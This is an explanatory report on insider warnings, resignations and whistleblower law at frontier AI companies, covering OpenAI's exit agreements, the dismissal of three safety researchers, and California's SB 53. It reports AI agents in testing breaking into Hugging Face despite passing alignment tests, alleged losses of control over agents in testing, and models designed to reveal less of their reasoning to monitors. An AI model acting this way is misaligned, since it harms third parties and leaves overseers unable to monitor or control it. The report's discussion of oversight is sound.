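# Whistleblowing and public resignations at frontier AI companies: how timing and channels shape their impact

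## What forms does a warning from inside an AI company take?

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2024, current and former employees of frontier companies have repeatedly told outsiders that their employer, or the whole industry, is creating a serious danger. The dangers they describe range from a carelessly developed chatbot to military contracts to human extinction. In this report, "insider warning" means any such statement, however formal it is and whoever hears it.

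The most widely seen of these warnings came on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons on the social network X. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quoted his charge that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human ability and helps to build its own successors. Coxon could instead have complained to a manager, written to a regulator, talked to a journalist anonymously, or stayed and criticised the company openly.

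### Whistleblowing, exit and voice

Warnings from inside a company are commonly called whistleblowing. *Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985) identifies four elements of it: a whistleblower, a complaint, a recipient and the organisation concerned. In the paper's definition, now a standard one in academic work, whistleblowing occurs when a present or former member of an organisation tells someone who may be able to act about illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the employer's control.

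Under Near and Miceli's definition, a whistleblower can be someone who has already resigned, someone who stays anonymous, or an auditor whose job is to report problems. A chief executive who cancels a dangerous project is not a whistleblower, because the definition covers only people who lack the authority to stop the practice themselves.

Near and Miceli take the word "illegitimate" from the sociologist Max Weber, for whom an organisation's authority to do something depends on its members and society accepting that it may. An employee who only suggests a better way of doing what the company is entitled to do is a dissenter, not a whistleblower. The term clearly covers a company that falsifies its accounts, but it is hard to apply to AI companies, which train more powerful models openly while some of their own staff believe that the work could kill everyone. Many insiders dispute whether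 a private company has the authority to take such a risk. A definition of whistleblowing that fits AI has to cover a member or former member disclosing either wrongdoing or danger to someone who may be able to act on it.

Researchers have also disagreed about who must receive a complaint for it to count as whistleblowing. Some of the writers whom Near and Miceli reviewed counted only complaints to outsiders. Near and Miceli count internal complaints too, because the people in charge learn from them that someone knows about the wrongdoing and wants it to stop.

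The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that an unhappy member of an organisation can leave it ("exit") or object in the hope of changing it ("voice"). Whistleblowing is a form of voice. So is staying and arguing against a contract, whereas a researcher who quietly takes another job has used exit. Some people do one and then the other. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 for METR, an AI research organisation, and only later wrote on X that "we may not survive this", according to a profile of Coxon in Mint.

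A public resignation combines exit and voice. The person gains freedom to speak but loses access to the company's models, meetings and decisions. At a later Stanford University event, which NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* covered, Coxon said he remained unconvinced that he was having more impact outside than he would have had by staying to do safety research. He did not rule out going back.

### Eight forms of warning

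One person often uses several forms in turn. Alex Turner, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, first worked inside the company to oppose Google's 2026 agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Turner sent Demis Hassabis, then the lab's chief executive, 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives who, by Turner's account, had not finished evaluating them when Google signed. Turner left in June, published the essay *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), and testified under subpoena to the New York City Council on 5 October.

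A warning's audience largely determines what it can contain. An internal report can include the test results that worry an employee because an executive may already be entitled to see them, but the general public is not. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign the company's agreement for departing staff but still had confidentiality duties from when he joined. He said so at the time, as *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* recounts; it was published by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which helps insiders find legal support. Warnings to wider audiences therefore usually include less documentary evidence. Leaks are the main exception, but their readers have to trust a journalist's judgement of an unnamed source.

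Anonymity also varies within a single form of warning. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six withheld their names, including four who still worked at OpenAI. A complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) followed within weeks. The letter about it was written on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

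An internal report can have a named author and still be unknown to the public for months. Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, alleges in a lawsuit that he repeatedly complained to supervisors about the safety of its chatbot Grok, and that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present his concerns to its leadership. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported the allegations the following June.

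In a leak, the public learns the content of a warning but not its source. In October 2026, unnamed people told the *Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for sharing information with an outside safety organisation. Common Dreams covered the story in *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information.

Other insiders have criticised AI companies in the press under their own names. Zoë Hitzig's critique of OpenAI appeared in February 2026, the same week as another prominent departure that CNN (2026) covered. Andreas Kirsch was still employed at Google DeepMind when he told a reporter that he was "incredibly ashamed" of the Pentagon agreement, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

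| Form | Who hears it | Is the speaker named? | What evidence it can carry | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal report | Managers, executives, the board or a company hotline | Usually; some hotlines take anonymous reports | Confidential documents and test results | Devin Kim's complaints to xAI supervisors about Grok |
| Complaint to a regulator | Agency officials | Often only to a lawyer or the agency | Contracts, records and statements about possible breaches of law | The 2024 SEC complaint about OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements |
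| Leak to the press | A journalist, then readers | To the journalist only | Documents or first-hand accounts that the journalist can check | The 2026 story of three dismissals at OpenAI |
| Public resignation | Anyone online, then news audiences | Yes | Personal experience and opinion, seldom documents | Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic |
| Newspaper essay | General readers and policymakers | Nearly always | A longer argument that has passed an editor | Zoë Hitzig's critique of OpenAI |
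| Joint letter | Company leaders, legislators and the public | Some or all signatories | Agreement among several insiders, with little detail | *A Right to Warn*, with 13 signatories |
| Testimony | Legislators, and the public through the record | Usually | First-hand accounts that legislators can question | Coxon, Kokotajlo and Turner at the New York City Council |
| Public statement by current staff | Colleagues, management and the public | Yes | Criticism or confirmation from someone who still has access | Andreas Kirsch on Google's Pentagon agreement |

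### Facts, judgements and forecasts

A warning from inside an AI company can be a disclosure of a hidden fact, a judgement of the company's conduct, or a forecast. For example, an engineer who learns that her company skipped a safety test before releasing a model could disclose that it skipped the test, say that it treats safety as a formality, or predict that a company that works like this will eventually cause a disaster. People often make all three claims together, but a listener has to check each in a different way.

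OpenAI's old exit agreements are the clearest AI example of a hidden fact. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that the company had pressed departing staff to sign documents that permanently forbade them to criticise it or to mention that the documents existed. AIWI records that OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of publication, and that its chief executive Sam Altman promised the next day not to cancel any former employee's vested equity. Anyone with a copy could confirm that the agreements existed, although how much Altman had known remained open to dispute.

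A warning can criticise a company's conduct without revealing a secret. Caitlin Kalinowski resigned from OpenAI in March 2026 over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI defended the agreement publicly, telling NPR that it ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons (Michigan Public, 2026). Both sides knew about the deal but disagreed about whether it was acceptable. More documents might narrow such a disagreement, for instance by showing how strictly a contract binds the customer, but they will not settle what a company ought to sell to a military.

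Forecasts are even harder to check. Coxon told the New York councillors that humanity is "more likely than not" to lose control of advanced AI if things go on as they are. At the same hearing, Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". No leaked file could prove either number, so listeners can only examine the reasons behind them, and public facts can help with that. Kokotajlo argued that companies are already bad at noticing when an AI system has aims its makers did not intend. He cited an incident OpenAI had disclosed, in which AI agents under test broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. He said the agents had scored reasonably well on tests of their alignment (how far a system's behaviour matches what people intend), and that OpenAI took days to discover the break-in.

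The warnings in most of the well-known public resignations consist of judgements and forecasts. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, wrote in February 2026 that "the world is in peril". CNN found only vague references to Anthropic in his letter. Manthorpe (2026), in *Do the latest AI resignations actually mean the world is in 'peril'?*, noted that Sharma did not exactly explain the peril, and that industry observers read meaning even into departures where the person says nothing. Turner is a partial exception because the fate of his 25 pages was news to outsiders, but even his account mainly supports a judgement that Google failed to keep its ethical promises. Confidentiality duties explain part of this pattern. Many of these people also left because of where they thought the technology was heading, so there may have been no secret document to disclose.

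Supporters and critics have called Coxon a whistleblower, but Mint reports that he rejects the label. In his view, he revealed no company secrets and only repeated in public what AI researchers tell each other in private. He also said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later.

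On Near and Miceli's definition he is probably right, since he disclosed no hidden practice and accused Anthropic of no particular breach. If the definition also covered danger, it would be less clear that he is right. His report of those private conversations gave outsiders some information they could not easily get about how many people inside the companies share his fears. His later testimony also came closer to disclosing conduct when he told the council that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that people "do not check it that carefully anymore". Still, "insider warning" describes his resignation post better than "whistleblowing" does.

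Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* observes that technology companies sometimes dispute whether a source is a whistleblower or just a disgruntled employee. Calling someone a whistleblower also leads the audience to expect a revelation, so critics can fault the speaker for not providing one, even though the speaker never promised to. Legal protection depends on what a person reports and to whom, not on whether they are called a whistleblower.

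### Why shares matter to anyone who leaves

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, which vest, or become the employee's own, only after a set period of work. Someone who resigns earlier loses any unvested shares. Coxon left Anthropic after four months and told Axios that staff there had to work six months before any shares vested, so he left with no equity. A commentator in Fortune (2026) thought this protected him from the accusation that he was about to profit from Anthropic's coming stock market flotation while telling others not to.

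OpenAI's exit agreements put departing employees' vested shares at risk. When Kokotajlo refused to sign, he believed he was giving up shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and news outlets valued them at between $1.7 million and $2 million. Economists call a sacrifice of that size a costly signal. It is evidence of sincerity because an insincere person would be less willing to make it.

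Shares that a person keeps are harder to interpret. Coxon still holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, and when an interviewer at Stanford pressed him about it, he called it "blood money" and said that he liked money. An OpenAI shareholder who calls for AI companies to slow down appears to be arguing against his own interest, but some sceptics suspect that talk of dangerously powerful AI is a way of advertising it, in which case a warning could raise the value of the shares. Coxon evidently had this suspicion in mind when he wrote in his resignation post that it was "not a marketing stunt".

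### Reach, credibility and effect

A warning's reach is how many people see it, its credibility is how many believe it, and its effect is what changes because of it. Reach does not measure credibility or effect. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the day after he published it, according to Axios, but one person can view a post several times, and view counts do not measure how many people read the whole post or agreed with it.

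Even people who knew the industry well disagreed about Coxon's claims. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Mint reported that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but questioned his claims about the future. A person can find a speaker sincere and still think the forecast is wrong. Giving up shares is evidence that the speaker is sincere, but it is very little evidence that the forecast is right.

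A warning can reach a wide audience and still have no effect. More than 600 Google employees publicly asked their chief executive to reject the Pentagon agreement, and Google signed it hours later. The SEC complaint against OpenAI, by contrast, was written for a handful of officials. Nobody has disclosed whether the SEC acted on it, but within the month five US senators wrote to Altman, citing both the complaint and the news coverage of OpenAI's agreements.

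Effect also seems to matter to most people who report wrongdoing. Near and Miceli cite a 1981 survey of US federal employees in which about 80% of respondents ranked whether a report would work among their two most important considerations, while about 40% chose protection from retaliation. Effect is the hardest of the three to measure, because a warning is seldom the only event that could explain what follows. Within days of Coxon's post, the leaders of rival AI companies agreed that development should slow down. But Mint describes the post as a match dropped on a growing pile of worrying developments, and the sequence of events alone cannot show how much the post contributed.

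## What do staff risk when they speak out?

People who give a warning can face consequences immediately, though the warning may take months to have any effect, if it has one at all. Staff of frontier AI companies who speak out risk breaking a contract, being fired or sued, and losing their shares. They may also have trouble finding another job, because the industry has few employers. Dismissal matters little to someone who is already leaving, but they may hold years of pay in company shares. An employee who wants to stay can lose their job and the access that made their warning worth hearing.

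Most of what the public knows about the risks of speaking out comes from two episodes at OpenAI. In 2024 a departing employee exposed the company's exit agreements, and in 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's exit agreement barred departing employees from criticising the company, mentioning the agreement, or doing anything that might harm OpenAI's finances or reputation. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, risked losing their vested shares, which were pay they had already earned. The threat appears to date back to 2017, according to AIWI.

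The ban on mentioning the agreement protected its other terms, because employees who resented signing it could not warn colleagues who had yet to leave. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom AIWI quotes, argued that nobody outside knew about the agreements because everyone before Daniel Kokotajlo had signed. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether former OpenAI staff were silent because they had no complaints or because they had promised not to make any.

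Kokotajlo had spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, mainly working on forecasts. He announced his departure on the online forum LessWrong in April 2024 without mentioning the agreement. On 11 May he confirmed in a comment there that he had refused to sign it and expected to lose his shares, worth nearly $2 million, as a result. He said he wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI, though he did not yet know what he would say and was "a bit scared of media attention".

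His comment spread on X, and Kelsey Piper's investigation appeared in Vox on 17 May. Within a day, Sam Altman apologised and said he had not known that the agreements let OpenAI take back equity. Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had known about those provisions and signed off on them. OpenAI confirmed in a memo that it would not take back vested shares, whether or not a person had signed the agreement, and promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit agreement. It would also release former employees from theirs, unless OpenAI had promised not to criticise them in return.

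Kokotajlo therefore seems to have kept his shares, though he could not have known this when he refused to sign. Outsiders have found it hard to check whether OpenAI kept its word to other former staff. One estimate on LessWrong is that more than 500 people may have signed, and AIWI counts five who have said publicly that OpenAI released them, though others may have had no reason to announce it. AIWI also cites Lawfare, a legal publication, which observed that the promises did not change the law, so any frontier company could still propose similar terms.

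In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the SEC that the company's non-disclosure agreements broke federal whistleblower law by preventing staff from warning regulators. This was a more serious charge than stifling public criticism, because a company has a much weaker claim to withhold evidence of danger from the authorities than to protect its reputation. In August, Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman to ask about possible SEC investigations and how many employees had asked to disclose information to federal authorities. OpenAI had already made its main concessions in May, so the press exposure probably did more to produce them than the complaint did.

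### Exit terms since 2024

Anthropic, like OpenAI, had used such clauses. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, wrote on LessWrong that the company had been removing non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements since 1 June. He added that Anthropic would not enforce the existing terms and that people who had signed them were free to say so.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compares the main AI companies in its AI Safety Index. AIWI reports that in the January 2026 edition, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10 for stating explicitly that its confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety. OpenAI and Google scored 7. Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored 0 because they had disclosed no such protection. Employees at these companies have no public promise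 to point to if a dispute begins, though their contracts do not necessarily forbid warnings.

Staff still owe confidentiality under the contracts they signed when they joined, so the reforms of 2024 freed opinions much more than evidence.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Unlike Kokotajlo, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni did not choose to leave OpenAI. All three worked on safety there and had been pressing the company to keep its models easy to monitor. Current reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, which people can read for signs of misbehaviour. The three had raised concerns inside OpenAI about new designs that could make models more capable but harder to understand.

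Two of them also dealt with outsiders, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Balesni helped write a proposal for companies to agree not to pursue designs that hide a model's reasoning. He said that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the evaluator that OpenAI had agreed to let investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. METR contracted Greenblatt to help analyse the records, and Korbak messaged him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on the encrypted messaging app Signal.

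On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt. A week later OpenAI summoned all three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

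The Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October, and OpenAI confirmed them without naming anyone. The three researchers published a letter on 8 October. OpenAI defended its decision the next day in a statement that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) printed in full. The company's research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said that they had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, that they forgave good-faith mistakes, and that they generally kept individual employment matters private.

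OpenAI gave other journalists slightly more detail. It described a pattern of misconduct to Forlini (2026) for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, but did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. It told NPR, for *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that all three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

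The three researchers gave different accounts of why OpenAI fired them. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report in ABC News, recorded Korbak as saying that OpenAI told him orally it was over how he had communicated with METR, that he received no details and nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said that OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email.

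*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, explains that Wang's access dated from a period when she helped with recruiting, and that the IT department had not acted on her request to remove it. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman later told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves it unclear what Wang did wrong. All three researchers deny being The Information's source or sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Greenblatt also denies being the source.

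Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak's job required him to talk to METR, but that did not automatically allow him to use any channel or share any information. The researchers wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies for the investigation "in real time", so someone could have broken a rule without meaning to. OpenAI says it forgives such mistakes, which implies that it found something worse, but it has not said what.

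Some evidence supports OpenAI's claim that it did not punish speech. While working there, Balesni had written on X that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and glad to be allowed to say so. By the three researchers' own count, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for slower AI development, so if the company had wanted to dismiss people simply for their opinions, it could have dismissed hundreds.

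These three had done more than express opinions, though. They were trying to limit which models OpenAI could build and to let outsiders see more of its work, which a company might tolerate less easily than criticism. OpenAI has not publicly identified any of them as the source of the leak that started the investigation. Without the evidence behind the dismissals, outsiders cannot tell whether the company punished a serious breach or used minor ones as a pretext. Balesni first wrote that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. After the Journal's report, he said that part of him hoped it was only a badly run investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

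In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and he maintains that he was really dismissed for taking security concerns to the board. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* accepts that a company can have legal, ethical and practical reasons not to explain a dismissal. Without an explanation, however, the remaining staff have to guess what conduct could get them dismissed.

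Korbak, who is a party to the dispute, told the Journal that former colleagues had become afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Current employees have mostly kept quiet in public, perhaps because they are afraid, but perhaps because they trust the company's decision or do not want to discuss a personnel matter.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They also asked him to explain by 13 November what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. No reply had become public by early December. The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers", although the researchers say they leaked nothing and raised their concerns internally or with outsiders OpenAI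 had approved. If their account is right, staff can lose their jobs for using the channels that companies recommend.

### Lawsuits and later careers

The threat of a lawsuit can silence people even if the company never sues. Former employees who face a broadly worded agreement cannot be sure what they can say in an interview without breaking it, and defending a case costs money even if they win. Kokotajlo and the three researchers have faced no reported lawsuit from OpenAI. Some insiders have themselves sued or raised the possibility of suing. Devin Kim sued xAI over his dismissal, and Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor who represented Kokotajlo and his fellow signatories for free, said in 2024 that they would consider suing OpenAI if necessary.

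The evidence on later careers is more encouraging, though it covers few people. AIWI has followed the seven named signatories of the *Right to Warn* letter. Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton now run AI research non-profits, while William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler work at Anthropic. Neel Nanda kept his job at Google DeepMind, where he leads a research team. Carroll Wainwright joined an organisation he has not named, and AIWI could not establish where Ramana Kumar works.

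Publicly criticising the industry did not end this group's careers in it. But experienced researchers with rare skills can find work more easily than most employees, and the six people who withheld their names from the letter evidently thought the risk was real. Dismissal for mishandling information may also do more lasting damage than resignation, because other employers also have confidential information to protect.

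### The companies' case for confidentiality

Frontier companies have strong reasons to keep secrets, because the design of a leading model is commercially valuable and other people are trying to obtain it. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that a Saudi national accused of bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI was arrested only weeks before the dismissals. When Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to give METR staff access similar to an employee's, it excluded model architectures, which it considered especially likely to leak.

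Keeping designs secret can also make AI safer. A leak meant to warn the public about a dangerous technique could help spread it. If rivals learn that a model performs better when it writes down less of its reasoning, they have a reason to copy the idea. Korbak and colleagues made this point in their own defence, writing that the article in The Information had undermined their work on limits across companies. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also worried about starting a race towards models that nobody can monitor.

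Confidentiality also protects candid argument inside a company, because engineers and executives are more willing to admit doubts in writing if they do not expect their words to appear in the press. OpenAI defended the dismissals by saying that its work requires "a high degree of trust". The researchers also appealed to trust, but argued that abrupt and unexplained dismissals destroy it. Both claims are plausible, since executives may stop recording doubts after a leak and researchers may stop raising them after a colleague's sudden dismissal.

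None of this justifies a non-disparagement clause. Confidentiality terms already protect designs and private discussions, and a former employee who calls a company reckless on the basis of published facts reveals no secrets. The clause mainly protects the company's reputation. When a company asks the public to trust it with a dangerous technology, former employees' honest opinions are some of the best evidence available.

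### Where confidentiality stops justifying silence

Companies have a stronger case for keeping secret how a model works than for keeping secret the harm it has caused or nearly caused. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, concerns information about such harm. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, state lawyers allege that OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. They also allege that it answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

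If the claims are true, trade secrecy is a poor excuse for withholding so much. Knowing how many times agents escaped would not help a competitor build a better model. A full incident log might expose unfixed security weaknesses or name other organisations that the agents attacked. Those risks are a good reason to give the log to officials in confidence instead of publishing it, but they do not justify keeping it from officials.

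The argument for silence also weakens when managers have heard a warning and failed to act. Constantin reports the House Democrats' claim, taken from the New York Times, that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, the employees had already used the internal route, and outsiders such as Hugging Face were still exposed to a danger they knew nothing about.

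A company could object that an employee often knows only some of the relevant facts. An engineer may not know that another team has already added a safeguard, and no company could protect its secrets if every worried employee could decide alone what to publish. These are serious objections to unrestricted disclosure, but they are much weaker when the employee tells a regulator or an independent evaluator who can hear the company's side and check the facts before anything becomes public.

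Monitorability is a harder case because a model's design can itself make the model difficult to monitor. Anthropic excluded architectures from METR's access, which could hide the feature that worried the three OpenAI researchers. As a partial solution, an employee could disclose that a new model writes down much less of its reasoning without explaining how the company achieved this. Balesni says he did something similar when he removed company secrets from his proposal. Even disclosing that a model writes down less of its reasoning could encourage competitors, so an employee would still need to choose the audience carefully.

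Independent evaluators who work inside a company could be such an audience. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

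These terms protect OpenAI from publication of an employee's mistake or rumour. They may also keep something alarming that an employee has seen out of the public report if the employee has no document to support it. The three dismissed researchers objected that the arrangement would make it easy for OpenAI to hide things and fell short of Altman's September promise to give evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Employees must also be willing to talk to the evaluators, and Wang said she feared they would be too afraid to say what was really happening.

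Nobody appears to have published a survey of how many staff at the main AI companies know or trust their employer's reporting policy. Outsiders cannot examine the policy at most of these companies. When AIWI's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025) came out, OpenAI was the only frontier company that had published its policy. In January 2026 it was still the only major one with a full policy online, though Anthropic had shared details of its own and committed to publishing it. OpenAI's policy prohibits retaliation and recognises the right to report to government agencies. But AIWI's preliminary review found that the protection against retaliation may be voluntary rather than legally binding.

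## Where can staff report in confidence, and what does the law protect?

The law protects employees from retaliation more firmly than a company's own reporting policy does, but only if they make a protected disclosure. Whether a report qualifies depends on what it contains and who receives it. For example, sending test results to a state attorney general can qualify, while posting the same results on X may not.

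The answers depend heavily on the details, so an imaginary case helps. A safety researcher in California tests her company's new model and finds that it gives expert-level help with making a biological weapon. Under its published safety rules, the company will not release a model that does this. She believes it has released the model anyway. She has the test logs and a message from a manager approving the release, but does not know whether another team added a safeguard in the last few days.

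| Route | Who receives the report | What she must have grounds to believe | Who can use it | What she gets if the company retaliates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company channel | A manager or an anonymous internal process | Depends on the policy, above a minimum in California | Depends on the policy | Whatever the policy promises, plus any legal rights |
| California's frontier AI law | The state Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues | That there is a catastrophic danger or a breach of that law | Employees who work on serious safety risks | Court orders and legal fees, plus remedies under other state laws |
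| EU reporting tool | The European Commission's AI Office | That the company has breached the EU's AI Act | People who work with or for the company, and its shareholders | Protection under EU whistleblower rules, if they apply to her |
| US securities law | The SEC | That the company has broken securities law, for example by misleading investors | Employees and some outsiders | Protection from retaliation; the SEC may also pay an award for the tip |
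| Federal AI bill (not yet law) | Congress, the US Attorney General, regulators or managers | That there is a substantial and specific danger or a breach of federal law | Current and former employees and contractors | Her job back, double back pay and damages |

### Reporting inside the company

Telling a manager is the quickest route, and the manager may be able to get the release reversed the same day. The manager may also know about a safeguard that the employee has not heard of, which could resolve her concern.

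If an employee's manager approved the release that worries her, she will want to tell someone else. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to run an internal process for anonymous reports. The company must update her monthly on its investigation and response. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly, leaving out anyone a report accuses of wrongdoing.

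None of this requires the company to withdraw the model. She may also lose her anonymity. If only four people saw the failed test, executives can guess who reported it.

Beyond this legal minimum, staff depend on their employer's own policy, and few companies had published theirs by early 2026. California partly makes up for this by requiring frontier developers to inform staff protected by SB 53 of their rights, either with a notice at work or in writing every year.

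### California's SB 53

SB 53 gives the researcher her strongest protection outside the company. It came into force on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*, and applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that a report reveals either a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI law, which SB 53 also created.

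The California Legislature defined catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

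The researcher's test result concerns a biological weapon, so she may well be able to report it as a catastrophic risk. She needs reasonable grounds for her belief, but she doesn't have to prove that anyone will die.

She may find it easier to report a breach of the law. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. If her company's framework prohibits releasing a model that fails the test, releasing one is a breach. If the company stated in its published summary that the model passed, it may also have broken the law's ban on false or misleading statements, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. She can report either breach without showing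 that more than 50 people are at risk.

Under SB 53, an employee can also report that a company has broken its own published rules, though commentary sometimes overlooks this route. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), for example, write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the law protects safety disclosures only where the risk reaches the catastrophic threshold, which is true only of reports of danger.

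SB 53's protection depends on who receives the report. It covers reports to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, anyone with authority over the employee, and another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The employee can also use an existing state hotline. The law does not list journalists or outside evaluators such as METR as protected recipients.

The law's main weakness is that it covers few people. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The researcher should qualify, but an engineer on another team who comes across her results probably would not. He could still report a breach of the law under California's general whistleblower statute, but his claim would be much weaker if he reported only a danger. The definition mentions neither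 contractors nor former employees.

If the company fires her, she has to show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. These rules matter because employers seldom admit to retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies the accusation, and outsiders cannot tell who is right.

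A court can also issue a temporary order against the company before the case ends, and an appeal does not suspend it. The judge must consider how the company's conduct might frighten other employees into silence. But the order does not stop the company from disciplining an employee for something unrelated. The company could still argue that it was disciplining her for mishandling confidential files, which is what OpenAI accused the three researchers it dismissed in 2026 of doing.

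SB 53 also forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports, even if the company never tries to enforce those contracts. But the law offers little protection to someone who objects to military work, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

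The researcher could not count on the same protection elsewhere. New York and Illinois also have frontier AI safety laws, but a law can regulate AI companies without protecting their staff. Sayidali and colleagues write that most states protect only reports of legal violations, and they name New York as the exception. An employee there may therefore be protected when reporting a danger that breaks no law.

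### Europe's reporting tool

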